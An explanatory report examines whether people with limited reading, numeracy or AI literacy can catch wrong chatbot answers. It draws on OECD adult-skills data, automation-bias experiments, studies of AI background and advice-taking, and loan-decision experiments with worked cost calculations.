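# Can users with limited digital literacy oversee AI outputs?

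## What checking an AI answer requires, and how many adults have the skills

User oversight means relying on the person who uses an AI system to notice wrong outputs and to reject, correct or report them. Some laws depend on it, as do many products, including those that run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and produce answers in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT. User oversight works only if users can tell a wrong answer from a right one. That ability depends partly on how well they read, handle numbers, use digital tools and understand AI, and adults differ widely in all four. Most research on the question has measured knowledge of AI, and little has measured reading or arithmetic. Findings about one skill may not apply to another.

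Suppose a woman who reads with difficulty is looking after a four-year-old with a fever. She asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give, and it answers 10 millilitres up to four times a day. That is a usual dose of the weaker syrup sold for small children. Her bottle holds the stronger syrup for older children, so 10 millilitres would contain about twice as much of the drug. Nothing in the answer looks wrong. Bad medical answers are fairly common. Houston (2026), in *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, reported a test in which a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic".

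### The steps of a check

To catch the error the woman has to do five things, and a failure at any one of them lets it through.

1. Read the answer. She has to get through three paragraphs and pick out the dose, which takes literacy.
2. Suspect an error. She needs either some knowledge of medicines (that syrups come in different strengths) or some knowledge of AI (that a chatbot can produce a confident answer that is false).
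3. Find an independent source. The label on the bottle would do, or a pharmacist, or an official health website. Getting to the website and recognising it as official takes digital skill.
4. Judge between the two. She has to see that the label and the answer conflict, work out that "250 mg in 5 ml" is about twice "120 mg in 5 ml", and decide which source to believe. This takes closer reading than step 1, and arithmetic.
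5. Act. She has to set the chatbot's answer aside and do something else, which takes some confidence and somebody to ask.

Suspicion is probably the hardest part of checking to supply from outside, because a user who suspects nothing has no reason to start the other steps. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay that lists chatbots among its contributors, argues that an error which leaves no trace also removes the signal that would prompt a review. The argument is sound regardless of who wrote it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that LLMs produce. Among those who had encountered one, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Poor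 quality alerts only readers who know enough to recognise it, and these users were unusually well informed. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, and 82% of the users already knew that hallucinations exist. Even so, 14% could not say whether they had ever received one, and the survey could not count errors that respondents never noticed.

People don't routinely look for a second source either. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. People can learn lateral reading, which means opening new browser tabs to see how other sites treat the same claim. According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Can Digital Literacy Interventions Build AI Know-how?*, a Stanford team taught this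 and similar habits with videos of 15 and 45 seconds. In small experiments, about a quarter of adults aged 55 and over then used the techniques frequently in their own browsing, which is a good result for such short videos, but most did not.

Catching an error requires completing all five steps, so someone moderately good at each one can still perform poorly overall. If the woman completes each step 80% of the time, and her success at one doesn't affect the next, she catches only about a third of errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the steps are not independent, since someone who reads badly will struggle at several of them, but having to complete all five still lowers her chance of catching an error.

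### The skills, and two ways to measure them

Jeffrey Hancock, who founded the Stanford lab, defines digital literacy as the ability to find, evaluate, use and create information with digital tools. Finding, evaluating and using information are the skills that matter for checking an AI answer. AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems do, how they fail and how to use them. Hancock told Stanford Impact Labs that research on AI literacy is at a much earlier stage than research on digital literacy because the technology keeps changing. His example is the advice to spot fake images by counting fingers, which might have worked in 2024 but no longer does.

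Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages and risks. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information to make decisions. It draws on reading, numeracy and familiarity with how medicines and clinics work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that runs large international skills tests, counts evaluating a text as well as understanding it as part of literacy in *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*

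None of these can replace the others. A retired nurse who has never used a chatbot might notice the syrup error immediately, while a computing student who can explain how an LLM predicts its next word might miss the error and give the child 10 millilitres.

Researchers measure such skills either with a test or by asking people to rate themselves, and the two methods can give different results. People rate themselves against different standards, so someone whose friends all avoid computers may feel like an expert. Judging one's own work takes much the same knowledge as doing it, so people who know little are badly placed to see how little they know. Frequent use also makes a tool feel easy, which people can mistake for skill. Tests, however, sample only a few tasks in one language on one day, and tests of facts about AI go out of date. The two methods do give different results for AI literacy,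 so a study that reports "AI literacy" without naming the instrument omits important information.

People also misjudge how much they rely on AI. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave 342 Chinese undergraduates reasoning and information-evaluation tasks, some with ChatGPT to consult, and compared the students' estimates of their reliance on it with the chat logs. Agreement between the two was 0.41 on the study's index for students who simply used ChatGPT and 0.59 for those who answered a short reflection prompt before finalising their answer. The study used students' own ratings of their AI literacy and did not test it.

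### How many adults have the skills

The best figures on basic skills come from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Respondents took the survey on tablets. It covers literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal in a changing situation where the method is not obvious at the start. Scores run from 0 to 500, and the OECD divides them into levels. The shares below are averages across the participating OECD countries, from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

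| Skill | Adults at Level 1 or below | What an adult at Level 1 can do | What comes in at a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy | 26% | Find a fact on a single page, or a relevant link on a website, when the question points clearly to it | Comparing several pieces of text for relevance or credibility (Level 3) |
| Numeracy | 25% | Use whole numbers, decimals, common fractions and percentages in one or two steps, with little text around them | Evaluating simple claims and calculating in several steps (Level 2) |
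| Adaptive problem solving | 29% | Solve a simple problem with one stated goal and one or two sources of information | Adjusting to a change, if it is obvious or someone points it out (Level 2) |

Adults with low literacy often have low numeracy too. OECD analysts found that 31% of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy or numeracy. The share ranges from 13% in Japan to 61% in Chile, and is 24% in England and 37% in the United States. Of all adults at this level, 64% are weak in both skills, according to the OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?*. The OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* reports that 18% of all adults lack basic proficiency in all three skills (literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving).

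Adults at Level 1 can mostly read a chatbot's answer if it is short. In one part of the survey, respondents read single sentences and decide whether each makes sense. Adults in the middle of Level 1 get about nine in ten right, but they take around 6 seconds a sentence, compared with 4 for the strongest readers. The OECD analysts sort low-skilled adults by speed and accuracy into four groups of roughly equal size: fluent (fast and accurate), effortful (slow and accurate), surface (fast and inaccurate) and struggling (slow and inaccurate). For the slower groups, decoding words uses up attention that other readers can give to meaning.

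So a person at this level can usually reject an absurd sentence, but an LLM's wrong answers are seldom absurd. "Give 10 millilitres up to four times a day" makes sense, and the person has to compare it with another text to find out that it is false for this bottle.

The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* gives the chance that a person with a given score will succeed at tasks of each level. Someone with a literacy score of 200, which is in the middle of Level 1 and close to the low-skilled median of 199, succeeds at 67% of Level 1 tasks, 45% of Level 2 tasks and 19% of Level 3 tasks. At Level 3, readers weigh conflicting sources for credibility. About 57% of adults score below Level 3 in literacy. The average score is 260, and the chance of success at a Level 3 task is 40% for a score of 250 and 54% for a score of 275, so the average adult succeeds at close to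 half of Level 3 tasks.

However, a task's level depends heavily on how the material is laid out. The hardest Level 3 item in the survey resembles a check on an AI answer. Respondents read an employee's account of an online course and an advertisement for such courses, then pick out which of the advertised advantages the employee's experience supports. No sentence in one text matches a sentence in the other. An easier item, near the bottom of Level 2, also calls for a judgment about credibility. Respondents look at a page of short app reviews and choose what would make one of them more credible. Comparing the chatbot's dose with one clearly printed number on a label is surely closer to the easier item, provided the woman thinks to look at the label.

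The problem-solving test comes closer to measuring whether a user will check an answer. In the OECD descriptions, metacognitive processes (monitoring one's own progress towards a solution) appear from Level 2 upwards. Adults at Level 2 notice a change if someone prompts them or if it is easy to see. Nothing prompts users to notice that a chatbot's answer is wrong, and 68% of adults are at Level 2 or below.

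These numbers don't directly measure failure at oversight, because nobody in the survey checked an AI output, and success on a test item is only loosely related to catching a wrong dose at home. Experience can make up for weak reading: a man who has taken the same tablet for ten years can spot a wrong dose without reading the leaflet. The test also measures reading only in the language of the test. On average 38% of struggling readers are foreign-born, and many of them may read well in another language. A chatbot can often answer in that language, though the label on the bottle will still be in the local one. On the other hand, scores are lowest among people aged 55 to 65, and the survey excludes anyone older, even though older people take the most medicines.

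### Automation bias

People with strong skills can still check an answer badly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or one's own correct judgment. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s, where the people who made these errors were often trained pilots. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, used the term for errors made when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no prompt. Chatbot users can make both kinds of error, for example by following a wrong dose or by missing a warning that the answer left out.

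The clearest numbers come from an experiment with 80 undergraduates that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a simple flight simulator to track a target, watch gauges and respond to 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid gave no prompt for six events and gave instructions that contradicted the gauges for six others. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not.

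On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. When the aid gave no alert, they missed 41% of events, compared with 3% for the students who had no aid. The students underrated the aid, estimating its accuracy at about 82% when it was 94%, so blind faith in computers doesn't seem to explain their errors.

Professional pilots did no better in a related trial. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots also tended to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. Making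 pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in that study, though those who already felt accountable double-checked more often.

None of these experiments measured reading, numeracy or digital skill, so they cannot show how automation bias varies with skill. They do show that it can occur in people who don't lack these skills. The participants' task was easier than that of the woman with the syrup because the contrary evidence was on the same screen, while she has to find hers. But they also had less time, which made it harder, since a gauge event lasted ten seconds and she has all evening to check.

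Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Students in Ren's experiment who had ChatGPT but no reflection prompt accepted 62% of its wrong advice, while those who also had the prompt accepted 40%. Calibrated trust means avoiding both mistakes as far as possible by trusting the system according to how reliable it is on the matter at hand. Discernment measures how well a person separates right outputs from wrong ones. It is the share of correct outputs the person accepts minus the share of wrong outputs the person accepts. A perfect checker scores 1, and someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin scores 0.

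### When checking does more good than harm

In a hypothetical example, an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The user's discernment, the difference between those two rates, is 0.3. The aided students in Skitka's simulator had a similar discernment of 0.29. They accepted 94% of right directives and 65% of wrong ones, if a correct response to a correct prompt counts as acceptance.

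When an assistant with 90% accuracy gives 100 answers, the user catches 4 of the 10 wrong ones, acts on the other 6, and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones. Checking therefore removes 4 errors and creates 9 new ones. If the assistant improves to 99% accuracy and the user stays the same, the user catches an average of 0.4 of the 1 wrong answer in 100 and rejects 9.9 of the 99 right ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers the user accepts, and w the share of wrong answers the user accepts. Let E be the cost of acting on a wrong answer instead of rejecting it, and R the cost of rejecting a right answer instead of acting on it. Checking beats accepting everything when the errors it catches are worth more than the good answers it loses:

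(1 − p) × (1 − w) × E > p × (1 − a) × R

Dividing through gives a break-even point for the ratio of the two costs:

E / R > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / (1 − w)]

For this user, the second bracket is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The first bracket is the odds that an answer is right, which rise steeply as accuracy increases.

| Accuracy of the assistant | Wrong answers caught, per 100 | Right answers rejected, per 100 | Checking pays if E is more than |
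|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 1 × R |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | 2.25 × R |
| 99% | 0.4 | 9.9 | 24.75 × R |

The 80% row corresponds to the test that Houston reported, if "highly problematic" means wrong. As the assistant becomes more accurate, the same user's checks become less worthwhile, unless the user also learns to reject fewer right answers. Suppose the assistant is 99% accurate and accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A user who catches 40% of errors then does more good than harm only by rejecting fewer than about 4% of right answers.

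Users with the same discernment can have different break-even ratios. A very suspicious user who accepts 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also has a discernment of 0.3, but at 90% accuracy their break-even ratio is 6, because they reject so many right answers. With no discernment, the break-even ratio is 9, and anyone whose actual ratio is that high would do better to ignore the assistant. The formula also leaves out the effort of checking each answer, which should be added to the right-hand side of the first inequality and is larger for a slow reader.

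People who check a fallible aid badly can still do better than people with no aid. Skitka's aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the students who had only the gauges. The aided students got about 11 more events right where the aid was correct and about 6 fewer where it failed. These totals count all events equally, and if the events where the aid failed had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others, the students would have been better off without it.

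For the syrup, E is a double dose of paracetamol for a small child and R is perhaps a call to a pharmacist. E is therefore far more than 25 times R, and even clumsy checking is worthwhile when the assistant is right 99% of the time. For a benefit claim, E can be smaller than R. If a chatbot correctly tells a man that he qualifies for a payment and he doesn't believe it, he loses the money. If the chatbot is wrong and he applies anyway, he may lose only an afternoon filling in a form. In that case, with an assistant that is right 90% of the time, a man with this user's discernment would do better to believe every answer.

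## An experiment in nine countries on knowledge of AI and following its advice

Early experiments on automation bias recorded how often people followed a faulty aid, but not what they knew about the technology. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for a link between people's background in AI and how often they followed its advice, using a sample of about 9,000 adults. People with almost no background in AI changed their answers on its advice a little less often than others did. People with a modest background changed them most often, and the rate fell again among those with the most background. The differences are small, and the scale used to rate people's background measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

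### The task

The survey had about 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. The survey took place in 2022, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study in which American army cadets were given the same task.

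Each respondent looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country or to an adversary. A guide showed three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Respondents first practiced on five pictures, with no time limit and feedback after each answer. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten test pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be hidden completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

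After giving a first answer, the respondent usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The respondent could then keep the first answer or change it. In about one round in nine, the respondent received no advice, and the first answer was final.

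The researchers randomised whether the advice was right or wrong. Four of the eight kinds of advice were wrong, so a recommendation was right only about half the time, even when it came from an adviser with "extensive testing". Respondents didn't know this.

Respondents switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer only half the time, and people have little reason to switch when the adviser agrees with them. If respondents hardly ever switched in those cases, they switched in about 46% of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

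Most of them also had little reason to trust their own answers. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, and guessing would have got 2.5. It is sensible for someone who is guessing to switch when a well-tested adviser disagrees. The 23% therefore measures how far advice influenced people, and only some of that influence was automation bias.

### What the background index measures

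Horowitz and Kahn gave each respondent a score for background in AI, running from 0 to 1, which combines three parts.

| Part of the index | Weight | What the score rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1/5 | Two quiz questions about AI |
| Familiarity | 2/5 | Whether the respondent had heard about AI from friends or family, in the news or elsewhere |
| Experience | 2/5 | Programming experience, and whether the respondent had used certain applications and thought of them as AI |

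The quiz has the smallest weight, one fifth of the index, because only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both questions correctly. The rest of the index comes from people's reports of what they had heard, used or done. A respondent who had programmed, used many AI applications and read about AI everywhere could score 0.8 while failing the quiz, whereas one who passed it but reported no exposure would score 0.2, below the average of 0.23. The index therefore only loosely measures AI literacy, and it does not test reading, arithmetic or digital skill.

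Horowitz and Kahn predicted the curve before they ran the survey. They expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it and people with a lot of background to rely on it about as much as they should. They expected people in between to rely on it too much because of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The survey didn't ask respondents how well they thought they understood AI, so this explanation of the curve is an interpretation that the experiment did not test directly.

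### Where the curve peaks

In the raw averages, switching in response to AI advice rises with the index, peaks near the average score, then falls and levels out beyond a score of about 0.31. Three quarters of respondents score below 0.31.

The researchers also fitted a curve that adjusts for country, age, sex, education, political views, attitudes to AI, practice score and the difficulty of the round. It predicts the log-odds of switching, meaning the logarithm of the chance that a person switches divided by the chance that they don't. If x is the background score, the part of the log-odds that depends on it is

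1.289x − 1.547x²

The curve peaks where its slope, 1.289 − 3.094x, equals zero, which is at about x = 0.42. The average respondent, at 0.23, is more than one standard deviation (0.15) below this peak. In the fitted model, then, more background goes with more switching for at least three quarters of the public.

Horowitz and Kahn report a predicted switching rate of 20% for a score of 0. The rates below follow from that baseline and the coefficients.

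| Background score | Who has it | Predicted rate of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People with no background | 20% |
| 0.20 | The median respondent | 23% |
| 0.23 | The average respondent | 24% |
| 0.31 | The respondent at the third quartile | 24% |
| 0.42 | People at the peak | 25% |
| 0.86 | The highest scorer in the summary statistics | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody | 16% |

The predicted switching rate rises by less than one percentage point between the average respondent and the peak, so it makes little practical difference whether the true peak is at 0.23, as in the raw averages, or at 0.42. The rate changes more at the bottom of the scale, where people with no background switch about four percentage points less often than the average respondent.

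The fall at high scores is less certain. Horowitz and Kahn report that the rate drops to 16% at the highest level of background, but that is a prediction for a score of 1. The curve doesn't return to its starting level of 20% until a score of about 0.83, four standard deviations above the average. A curve of this type also has to come down as steeply as it went up, so it would show a fall even if people's behaviour levelled off. The raw averages do decline past 0.31, so some of the fall is probably real, but too few people have high scores to estimate its size.

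Of the three parts, familiarity shows the biggest rise. The predicted rate is 19% for people who had heard least about AI, peaks at 29%, and falls to 22% for those who had heard most. The corresponding figures are 20%, 25% and 18% for experience, and 22%, 25% and 16% for the quiz, though the 16% is for the 25 people in the whole survey who got full marks. Hearing about AI seems to have made more difference than knowing facts about it.

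The least experienced people may be reluctant to follow advice from human analysts as well as from an AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe them as slightly averse to algorithms, but the models behind the curve include only the rounds with AI advice. Respondents as a whole didn't consistently defer more to the AI than to humans. They switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human, and they preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in testing.

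The fitted curve also leaves out about a third (13,689 of 39,903) of the rounds with AI advice. Fitting the model requires answers on political ideology and attitudes to AI, and the questions about AI had a "don't know" option. People who know least about AI are presumably the most likely to choose that option, in which case the curve has the least data on the group that matters most for user oversight.

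### Education and skill at the task

The survey's closest proxy for general skills is education, measured on a scale from 0 to 5. It has a small positive association with switching. In the model with the background index, each step up the scale raises the odds of switching by about 4% (a coefficient of 0.036). A person with a 23% chance of switching at the bottom of the scale would have about a 26% chance at the top. In a simpler model of the rounds with AI advice, without the index, each step adds 0.7 percentage points to the chance of switching.

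More educated people therefore changed their answers on AI advice slightly more often. This is weak evidence about literacy, since many people with long schooling read or calculate badly and many with little schooling do so well. Still, it counts against the idea that educated users resist AI advice while uneducated users follow it.

Skill at the task made a larger difference. Respondents who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. That gap is wider than the one between people with no AI background and people at the peak of the curve. Respondents had seen their practice results, so those who did well had more reason to trust themselves, as well as more ability. Knowing the subject may help people check AI answers more than knowing about AI does.

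### Whether the switches were right

The main results score every switch as 1, whether the respondent corrected a mistake on good advice or dropped a right answer on bad advice. Some of the extra switching in the middle range of AI background may therefore have been useful, so the curve cannot show how overreliance changes with AI background. It also does not measure discernment, which requires separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

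An analysis in the appendix provides the study's best evidence that background in AI improves people's judgment as well as changing how often they switch answers. It covers only the switches that turned a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one, and measures the share that were improvements. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. But the share also depends on how many first answers were wrong, and it leaves out people who kept a wrong answer after hearing the right one.

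Horowitz and Kahn (2024) published the journal version under the same title in *International Studies Quarterly*. Its abstract reports the same sample size and curve as the preprint. The coefficients and rates above are from the preprint. Kahn and colleagues confirm the weights of the published index.

Kahn and colleagues do separate right advice from wrong. They looked at how 702 people from the nine-country sample, all 25 or younger and university-educated, responded in the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture. These people followed wrong AI advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. If the 9% is a share of all the trials, as the wording implies, and half the advice was wrong, they followed roughly 18% of the wrong advice. Some of the wrong advice would have matched a mistake they had already made, so it must have overturned a higher share of their right answers.

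The comparison group was 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who took the same test in May 2025. They switched in 14% of rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the young graduates and students, even though they had much more background in AI. Using the original weights, the cadets' average background score is about 0.39, close to the peak of the fitted curve, where people would be expected to switch most.

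The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with 52% for the public sample. Kahn and colleagues partly credit West Point's training in AI and military decisions, though they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that the cadets needed the adviser less because they were better at identifying the aircraft.

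Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young members of the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Trusting well-tested systems more is sensible outside the laboratory, where they usually do work better. In this experiment, however, the advice was right half the time under either description, so the description was no guide to its accuracy.

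The researchers could not randomly assign people's background in AI, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if a person learned more. The year of the experiment also matters, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and an index that gives so much weight to having heard of AI would place most people higher today. Familiarity with AI, the part of the index with the steepest rise, has surely grown since then, though Kahn and colleagues may be right that the average person's understanding has changed little.

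### Tested knowledge and willingness to use AI

The pattern is different when people's knowledge of AI is actually tested. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in seven studies that people who know less about AI are generally more willing to use it. Six of the studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice quizzes, one of 25 questions and one of 17. The other compared 27 countries using data on AI jobs, programming activity and coursework.

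Between 64% and 74% of respondents in four opinion polls expected the opposite, that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives the researchers asked at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

In one study, 234 American undergraduates took the 25-question quiz and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in the chatbot's text as written). Students with ten more correct answers rated their willingness about half a point lower on average. The link is weak, as differences in quiz scores account for only about 5% of the differences in willingness.

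Tully and colleagues think the reason is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A love poem written by a program may awe someone who doesn't understand pattern matching but seem like a trick to someone who does. In a representative sample of 1,006 Americans, people with lower scores were more likely to see AI as magical, which statistically explained part of their stronger preference for AI over a human.

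In a further study with 1,000 participants, people with lower scores were more interested in using AI than people with higher scores, even though they rated it as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. Their preference for AI therefore didn't come from thinking it worked better.

The pattern reversed when the type of task changed. Participants in the final study considered either tasks that seem to call for human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour, or tasks that seem to call for abilities machines share, such as logic or calculation. People with lower scores were keener on AI than people with higher scores for the first type of task, but less keen for the second.

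Careless answers could account for some of these results. Someone who clicks at random does badly on a quiz and lands near the middle of any scale of willingness or use. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, and those who failed tended to score lower on the quiz. The result held when the researchers excluded those students, and the reversal in the last study is hard to explain by carelessness alone, so the effect probably isn't just noise. But participants never had to accept or reject a particular answer from an AI, so the studies measure willingness to use AI and use of it, not whether the keener users would catch its mistakes.

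### Stated trust in health information

Reinhardt, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Who trusts AI for health information?*, surveyed representative samples in four European countries. According to a review by Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, people with higher AI literacy trusted health information from AI more, as did people who expected AI to perform well. Health literacy was not significantly linked to trust. People who trusted the information more were also much more likely to say they intended to use it.

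The review doesn't say whether the survey tested AI literacy or asked people to rate their own. This could change what the result means, because people who like a technology may rate their understanding of it highly. Among more than 13,000 hospital patients in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, those who called themselves experts on AI were far more likely to trust it for reliable health information (adjusted odds ratio 3.26). Only about 200 patients called themselves experts, and the study didn't test their knowledge.

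The lack of a link between health literacy and trust in AI is perhaps more important for user oversight. The survey provides no evidence that people who are good at finding and using health information are warier of a chatbot, or that people who struggle with it are. Health literacy could still help users check outputs, because two people can trust AI equally in general and differ greatly in whether they notice a wrong dose.

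### How the three findings fit together

| Study | What the researchers measured | Outcome | Who scored highest on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Mostly reported exposure to AI, with two quiz questions | Switching an answer after advice | People with a modest background |
| Tully and colleagues | Knowledge of AI, by quiz in six of seven studies | Willingness to use AI, preference for it or reported use | People with less knowledge, if the task seems to need human qualities |
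| Reinhardt and colleagues | AI literacy and health literacy | Stated trust in AI health information | People with higher AI literacy; no link for health literacy |

These results need not conflict, because AI literacy and reliance each cover more than one thing. A person can have a lot of exposure to AI and still know little about it. Someone who follows AI news and uses AI every day, but couldn't pass a quiz on it, would score middling or high on Horowitz and Kahn's measure and low on that of Tully and colleagues. Both studies suggest that this person would rely on AI fairly readily.

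People who want to use AI more don't always believe it is more accurate. Tully's less knowledgeable participants wanted to use AI more but rated its abilities lower than those with higher scores did. Similarly, more AI-literate people expressed more trust in AI in the European survey, and Horowitz and Kahn found that trust in AI rose with background in it. In an experiment on health disclaimers, however, less AI-literate users were more trusting.

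The kind of task also matters. Comparing wing shapes is closer to calculation than to poetry, and Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were more enthusiastic about it for such tasks. This fits the rising part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, which covers most of their respondents.

A pharmacy assistant who has studied how LLMs work might trust a chatbot's general information about paracetamol more than her neighbours do, because she knows that such systems have become good at medical questions. She might also refuse to let it write a condolence card, though her neighbours would happily let it. If it gave her a dose that disagreed with the label on the bottle, she might reject the dose. She would appear more reliant on AI than her neighbours in a survey of trust, but might appear less reliant in a survey of willingness to use it. Of these three cases, only the conflicting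 dose would test whether she could oversee the chatbot.

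## Numeracy and the use of accuracy figures in loan decisions

Developers often tell users how accurate an AI system is, or how confident it is in a particular answer, and expect them to adjust how far they rely on it. Users then have to turn a percentage into a decision. In experiments so far, people who are good with numbers, or say they are, have not been consistently better at deciding when to follow AI advice. However, few of the participants are likely to have had serious trouble with percentages.

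### What to do with "75% accurate"

Suppose a clerk at a credit union wants to approve a loan, and a system that is 75% accurate recommends rejecting it. To decide whom to believe, she also needs to know how often she is right herself. Let p be the share of the system's answers that are right and h the share of hers. If the two make their mistakes independently, the chance that the system is right when they disagree on a yes-or-no decision is

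p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)h]

| How often the clerk is right | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 43% | 80% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 25% |

When a system is right in 75% of loan cases and a user has no other clue about a case, she should always follow the system if her own judgment is right less than 75% of the time, and always rely on her own judgment if it is right more often. Following the system in only 75% of cases is a tempting mistake. If she picks those cases at random and reverses the system's answer in the rest, she will be right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Following it every time would make her right 75% of the time, but she would catch none of its errors. The accuracy figure can help her decide whether to defer to the system in general, but that is different from overseeing it.

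An overall accuracy rate can also hide where the errors are. If 75% of applicants repay their loans, a system that approves everyone is 75% accurate but wrong about every applicant who defaults.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of how far a test's overall accuracy can differ from the share of its positive results that are correct. In the example, breast cancer screening detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. The test is right for about 90% of all the women, yet only 8 of the 107 positive results, or about 7%, are correct. Doctors often get this wrong too. The calculation takes more steps than adults at the OECD's Level 1 in numeracy can usually manage, and a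 quarter of adults are at that level or below.

### The loan experiments

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people use accuracy figures badly because they don't understand them. They recruited 316 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the answers of the 281 who passed the attention checks and didn't rush. For each of ten loan applications, participants read details such as income, credit history and loan size, and decided whether to accept or reject it. They then saw an AI system's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned an extra 10 pence for each correct decision.

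One group saw only the system's recommendation. A second group also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read that figure with an analogy. The analogy said the system was about as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains, depending on the participant. The system was actually right in seven of the ten cases.

Neither the accuracy figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people agreed with the system or switched to its answer. Final decisions were correct 54% of the time in the group without the figure, 55% in the group with it and 48% in the group with an analogy, which was significantly worse. People who always copied the system's answer would have been correct 70% of the time.

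The researchers measured numeracy with the Subjective Numeracy Scale, on which people rate their own ability and comfort with numbers. They chose it over a test because people find numeracy tests stressful. Their results for the most and least numerate quarters of the sample, and for everyone in between, were very similar:

| Outcome | Highest quarter | Middle half | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
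| Final decisions that agreed with the system | 69% | 69% | 71% |
| Switched to the system's answer after disagreeing | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Wrong first answers corrected on right advice | 35% | 41% | 39% |
| Right first answers kept against wrong advice | 35% | 43% | 44% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 50% | 52% | 55% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The fourth row, on wrong advice, is especially noisy because each person received only three wrong recommendations and had often made the same mistake already.

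Participants often accepted wrong recommendations. Their final decisions were wrong 48% of the time, and about half of those errors came from agreeing with the system when it was wrong. Since 30% of the system's recommendations were wrong, participants must have accepted about 80% of the wrong ones, compared with about two thirds of the right ones. Their discernment was therefore about −0.14, which is worse than tossing a coin. In a pilot study without the system, people got only 43% of the cases right, so a wrong recommendation was more likely than a right one to match what participants already thought. The negative score therefore doesn't mean that they preferred bad advice.

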